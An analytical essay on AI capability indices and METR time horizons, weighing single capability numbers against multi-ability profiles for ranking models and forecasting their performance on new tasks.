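| AA-Omniscience, hallucination rate | 15% | 51% |
| Output tokens per task | 62,000 | 27,000 |
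| Cost per task | $1.99 | $3.26 |

The hallucination rate is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting it doesn't know, as a share of the questions it doesn't get right. Out of 100 questions, Argon gets 50 right and about 8 wrong, while Astra gets 63 right and about 19 wrong. Version 5.0.1 gives accuracy 10% of the total weight and avoiding hallucination 5%, so Argon gets half an index point more than Astra from this benchmark. If accuracy had all 15%, Astra would get about two points more than Argon. Assuming the September index used the same weights, this change alone would have broken the tie. The right weights depend on how much mistakes harm the user. Argon is the better choice for such questions if a wrong answer does more than about 1.1 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

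The tie is also a poor guide to value for money. Argon was cheaper only because of a 50% launch discount, and at the full price of $3.98 it would cost about 1.2 times as much as Astra. The winner of an index that included cost could therefore change because of pricing alone. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 52 for less than a quarter of Astra's cost, so a buyer has to decide whether one more index point is worth more than four times the price.

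Artificial Analysis also publishes indices for particular professions, whose weights are more clearly justified. Each index weights capabilities by how often they appear in real tasks in that field, according to the *Capability Indexes Methodology*. The finance and accounting index gives 30% to multi-step office work and 25% to business knowledge. Frequency is still an imperfect guide to importance, because a rare error in an audit can cost more than many routine ones.

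### When an order is enough

Many uses of a capability number only require it to rank models. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model has led for as long since. That would be true on any scale that ranks the models in the same order. The number of months one company takes to match another's best model would also be the same on any such scale, as would the amount of computation two developers need to reach the same level, because months and computation have their own units. A limit on development also requires only a ranking, provided evaluators can use the same tests to place new models above or below the limit. All these uses still depend on the weights, since different weights can change the ranking.

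We need units to say that one leap was larger than another, that progress has accelerated, or that an extra index point justifies a higher price. For very large differences, rough judgment may be enough. Lewis accepts that, even without a proper scale of democracy, people can tell that the United States and North Korea are further apart in how democratic they are than Iceland and the United States. In the same way, the advance from GPT-2 to GPT-5 was larger on any sensible scale than the advance from one minor update to the next. It is much less clear whether a doubling in the slope of an index shows that progress has accelerated. Researchers who report such a doubling should check whether it remains when they fit a different curve, keep the benchmarks fixed and draw a separate trend for each company.

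## Whether one number or a profile better predicts new tasks

People usually consult a capability number to find out how a model will do on tasks it hasn't been tried on. Predicting results on those tasks is therefore a fairer test of a single number or a profile than fitting existing scores.

Adding a dimension never worsens the best possible fit to existing scores, because a useless dimension can have a weight of zero. Ho and colleagues estimated 253 values from 1,324 scores, or about five scores per value. A second dimension would add an ability for each of their 179 models and a weight for each of their 38 benchmarks, leaving fewer than three scores per value. Some of the improvement in fit would then come from chance patterns that don't recur in new data, so the analyst has to hold back some scores and try to predict them.

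### What a fair comparison would hold constant

Some predictions are much easier than others.

| What the analyst holds back | What accurate predictions would show |
|---|---|
| Scattered cells of the score matrix | The method can fill gaps |
| The strongest models' scores on one benchmark | It can forecast stronger models from weaker ones |
| All but a few scores on a new benchmark | It can place a new test after a few results |
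| Tasks of a different kind | It measures something general |

A fair comparison would test the single number and the profile with the same models, known scores, test setup and information about the new task. To predict scores on a new benchmark from a single number, an analyst needs two values for the benchmark, a difficulty and a slope, while a profile of five abilities requires six, a difficulty and five weights. With results from only four models, the analyst can estimate the two values but not the six, so the single number has an advantage when results are scarce. The profile has the advantage if someone has already rated what the task demands, unless the analyst using the single number also has a rating of the task's overall difficulty.

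The four-axis extension of the ECI has passed the easiest of these tests, which is to predict single cells left out of the table. Four axes predicted them far better than one did, by a margin about 30 times its uncertainty. But the table also included people, whose results fit a single scale badly, so the gain may be smaller for models alone. Hardy and colleagues, who studied only models, also got better predictions by adding specific factors to a general one.

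### Forecasts from a few components

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, tried the harder task of predicting the performance of strong models from that of weak ones. Researchers usually make such forecasts by training a series of ever larger models and extending the trend, which is expensive. Ruan and colleagues instead collected the scores of 77 existing models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, common sense, school maths, programming, truthfulness and several languages.

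The first principal component captured nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together captured about 97%. The first was a weighted average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasised maths and coding, and the third mainly reflected programming. Within each model family, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of training computation (*R*² above 0.9), so each tenfold increase in computation added about the same amount. That amount was larger for some families than for others.

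To forecast scores on a harder benchmark, Ruan and colleagues passed a weighted sum of the components through an S-shaped curve, much as the four-axis extension of the ECI does with its abilities. They estimated the weights and the benchmark's difficulty from weaker models, then checked the predictions on stronger ones. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, they accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would do on two benchmarks for agents. They also used small models to forecast some abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly in large ones, and how much a model would gain from writing out its reasoning.

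These results support using a few dimensions rather than one, because programming ability drove agents' performance. Suppose the sum for an agent benchmark is the programming component plus half the general component, minus 1. Two models with a general component of 2 but programming components of 1 and −1 should score 73% and 27%. Someone who knew only the general component would predict the same score for both.

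But GPT-4 is a single model, and the sample ranged from very small models to large ones, which makes any measure of overall strength look like a good predictor. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in advance so they could check them on later models.

Kearns has since tested the method against two alternatives, using 19 short reasoning tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard collection. Kearns argues that principal components ignore measurement error and largely reflect model size, and proposes a factor model instead. In this model, size influences the abilities, and the abilities produce the scores together with some error.

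For each task in turn, Kearns estimated the models' abilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the lowest 80% of scores on the remaining task to work out how much each ability mattered on that task, and predicted the top 20%. The table gives the average squared error on a scale that stretches differences near the top and bottom.

| Method | Error on the top scores |
|---|---|
| Model size alone | 3.56 |
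| Principal components | 1.47 |
| Factors combined with size | 1.16 |

Benchmark scores clearly helped, since both methods that used them beat size alone. The evidence that factors beat components is weak. The combined method won on 12 of the 19 tasks, but a fair coin tossed 19 times has an 18% chance of landing heads at least 12 times. About 70% of the gap between the two averages came from one task, on which both methods did badly. Kearns found that the difference was not statistically significant.

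Both methods used five dimensions, so the experiment didn't test the most relevant alternative, a single capability number. It still gives a reason to be cautious about results that seem to favour a single number. When Kearns assumed a straight-line relationship between abilities and scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. With an S-shaped curve, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 37%. Kearns attributes the first factor's dominance to model size, but adding size to the S-shaped version hardly changed the 41% and 37% shares, so the drop from 72% seems to come mostly from the choice of curve.

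### Predicting time horizons from one number

Ho and colleagues used a single capability number to predict METR's time horizons. They fitted a straight line between that number and the logarithm of the time horizon on a random 60% of the models, then predicted the other 40% with an *R*² of 0.85.

Ho and colleagues ran the same test with individual benchmarks in place of the capability number. Only 18 of the 38 benchmarks had enough models in common with METR's data, and their median *R*² was 0.62. GPQA Diamond reached 0.75. FrontierMath reached 0.97, higher than the combined number, but on only about ten models. SWE-bench Verified had a negative *R*², meaning that predicting the average horizon for every model would have been more accurate. That is surprising because SWE-bench Verified tests software work and most of METR's tasks involve software, though chance has a large effect in samples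 this small. The comparison supports combining benchmarks over relying on one, but it doesn't show that one combined number is better than several, because Ho and colleagues didn't test a profile.

Their formula gives the time horizon in minutes as *e*^(3.69*C* − 4.58), where *C* is a model's capability. The table compares its results with METR's estimates from the older set of tasks.

| Model | Capability | Horizon from formula | METR's estimate |
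|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | 56 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 minutes | 86 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 94 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 138 minutes |

Some of these models were probably used to fit the formula, so the table illustrates the size of the errors but isn't an independent test. The formula puts the models in the right order but predicts only half of Claude Opus 4's measured horizon. An error of just 0.2 units in capability, or about four months of progress at the leading edge, doubles or halves the predicted horizon.

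The formula has predicted the horizons of later models reasonably well. If capability kept rising by 0.55 units a year, as Ho and colleagues projected, the formula implies that the best model would have a horizon of just under 40 hours in November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues measured horizons of up to 27 hours, on a newer set of tasks.

A forecast can't be much more precise than the measurements it predicts. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version, but individual horizons were much less certain. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3. If a forecast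 is wrong by a factor of two, the error could therefore come from the estimates of how long people take as easily as from the capability number.

The straight line may also be the wrong shape. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian's version predicted held-back results better on scoring rules that reward accurate probabilities.

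A forecast from February 2026 shows how fragile such predictions can be for newly released models. The forecaster wanted to estimate the horizons of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex before METR published its own estimates. Few benchmarks covered both models, so the forecaster added four benchmarks to the ECI, refitted it to ten benchmarks of agent work and difficult reasoning, and related the result to METR's horizons for eight earlier models.

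The first estimate for Opus was far above that for Codex, largely because of Opus's very high score on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Then Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores, including an even higher one on ARC-AGI-2. With these scores added, the fitting program estimated that ARC-AGI-2 was easier and a software benchmark harder than before, which moved Codex slightly ahead of Opus even though neither model had changed. The forecaster had suspected Anthropic of publishing only favourable scores, and had personally guessed that Opus 4.6's horizon was 8.7 hours. METR later estimated it at about 12 hours.

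A profile would have had the same problem, because it would have had to estimate several abilities from the same few scores. Still, knowing that the puzzles required a different ability from software work might have kept one puzzle score from dominating a forecast about software.

### Predicting single questions from a profile

ADeLe works at a finer level, using the levels of ability a question demands to predict whether a model will answer it correctly. Zhou and colleagues compared ADeLe with two kinds of predictor that learn from the question's text. One converts the text into a list of numbers and learns which lists tend to go with failure. The other is a language model further trained to predict success.

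ADeLe's predictions were better than both, especially for tasks and benchmarks not in the training data. One plausible reason is that a predictor trained on wording may learn that questions about triangles are hard, which doesn't help it predict performance on legal questions. ADeLe's ratings can carry over because level 4 for logical reasoning means the same in geometry and law.

Microsoft's figure of about 88% prediction accuracy for models such as GPT-4o is hard to judge without knowing how often the models succeed. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly, always predicting success will be right 80% of the time.

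Neither rival predictor is a single capability number. The comparison shows that information about a question's demands is useful, but an analyst could combine that information with one general ability. Consider a model with level 4.5 in knowledge and 2.5 in logic. One question requires level 4 in knowledge and level 1 in logic, and another requires level 1 in knowledge and level 4 in logic. A single ability and a single difficulty would give both questions the same chance of success, whereas the profile predicts success on the first and failure on the second. The profile's advantage in practice depends on how often such questions occur and how uneven the models' abilities are. Six of ADeLe's 18 scales predicted about as well as all 18, which suggests that a useful profile could be fairly short.

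### Where high scores failed to carry over

The tests so far mostly used tasks with answers that a program can check. METR's November 2026 update added tasks that require judgment, including some that matter for automating AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

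These failures alone don't refute a single number. Designing a good evaluation could be a very difficult task on a shared scale, one that models fail until their capability rises far enough. Stronger evidence against a single number would be a model that led the index but designed worse evaluations than its rivals, or years of rising index values without better designs. METR's ratings show some progress. A year ago the best models were "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations, and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar". These ratings are too coarse to show whether judgment improves as fast as coding does, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

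Progress is likely to lag on tasks that are harder to verify, because reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer. Developers have used it heavily for maths and code. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found since 2024 may not extend to harder-to-verify tasks, because the measures that accelerated were concentrated in those two fields.

Even within software and research, a model's success can vary greatly between tasks of similar length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how coding agents perform in the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. On METR's curve with a *β* of 1, a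 model with a 12-hour horizon should complete about 80% of three-hour tasks. An engineer who relied on that figure would expect about the right success rate on training checks but far too high a rate on inference code.

Naam uses the same company data to argue that benchmark trends greatly overstate what models can do at work. Naam calculates that the ECI implied the best model on 1 September could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% success. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's, which would put those estimates at about 12 and 9 minutes. Part of this gap comes from comparing the best model anywhere with the models each company used. When Naam matched the models, the ratios fell to 33 and 41.

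The 80% threshold also makes the gap look larger. If one in five tasks that employees assign were impossible, perhaps because a file was missing, no model could do better than 80% even on very short tasks, and every model's measured horizon would shrink to almost nothing. Naam discusses this objection. Impossible tasks would lower a horizon measured at 50% success much less, but the difference between 79% on one job and 25% on another would remain.

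### Which measure suits which purpose

A single number is usually enough to rank models that differ widely. It combines many noisy scores and needs little information about each model. It is much less reliable for models a point or two apart, where a different set of benchmarks could reverse their order.

When few models have been tested on a new benchmark, a single number is also the best starting point for forecasting scores on it. If one developer's models keep doing better or worse than predicted as results accumulate, an extra dimension is worth adding. Ruan and colleagues' programming component, for example, helped explain results on agent benchmarks, even though it accounted for only a small share of the variation in scores on ordinary benchmarks.

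Someone choosing a model for a job needs at least a score for that kind of work. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra led the general ECI with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. On Epoch AI's software index, Fable led with 167 to Astra's 164. These margins are small, so a software company would do better to try both models on its own work. With 50 representative tasks, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, which is small enough to detect a gap like the one between training checks and inference code.

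Judging a specific danger requires direct tests of the abilities involved, because a specialised model can be dangerous despite a modest general score. Epoch AI's cybersecurity index uses hacking-related benchmarks that the general index leaves out, and it can include models with too few scores for a general index value. A safety assessor also has to consider whether an attack requires several abilities at once. If a model lacks just one of them, a profile shows which one, while a single number might hardly change when the model gains it.
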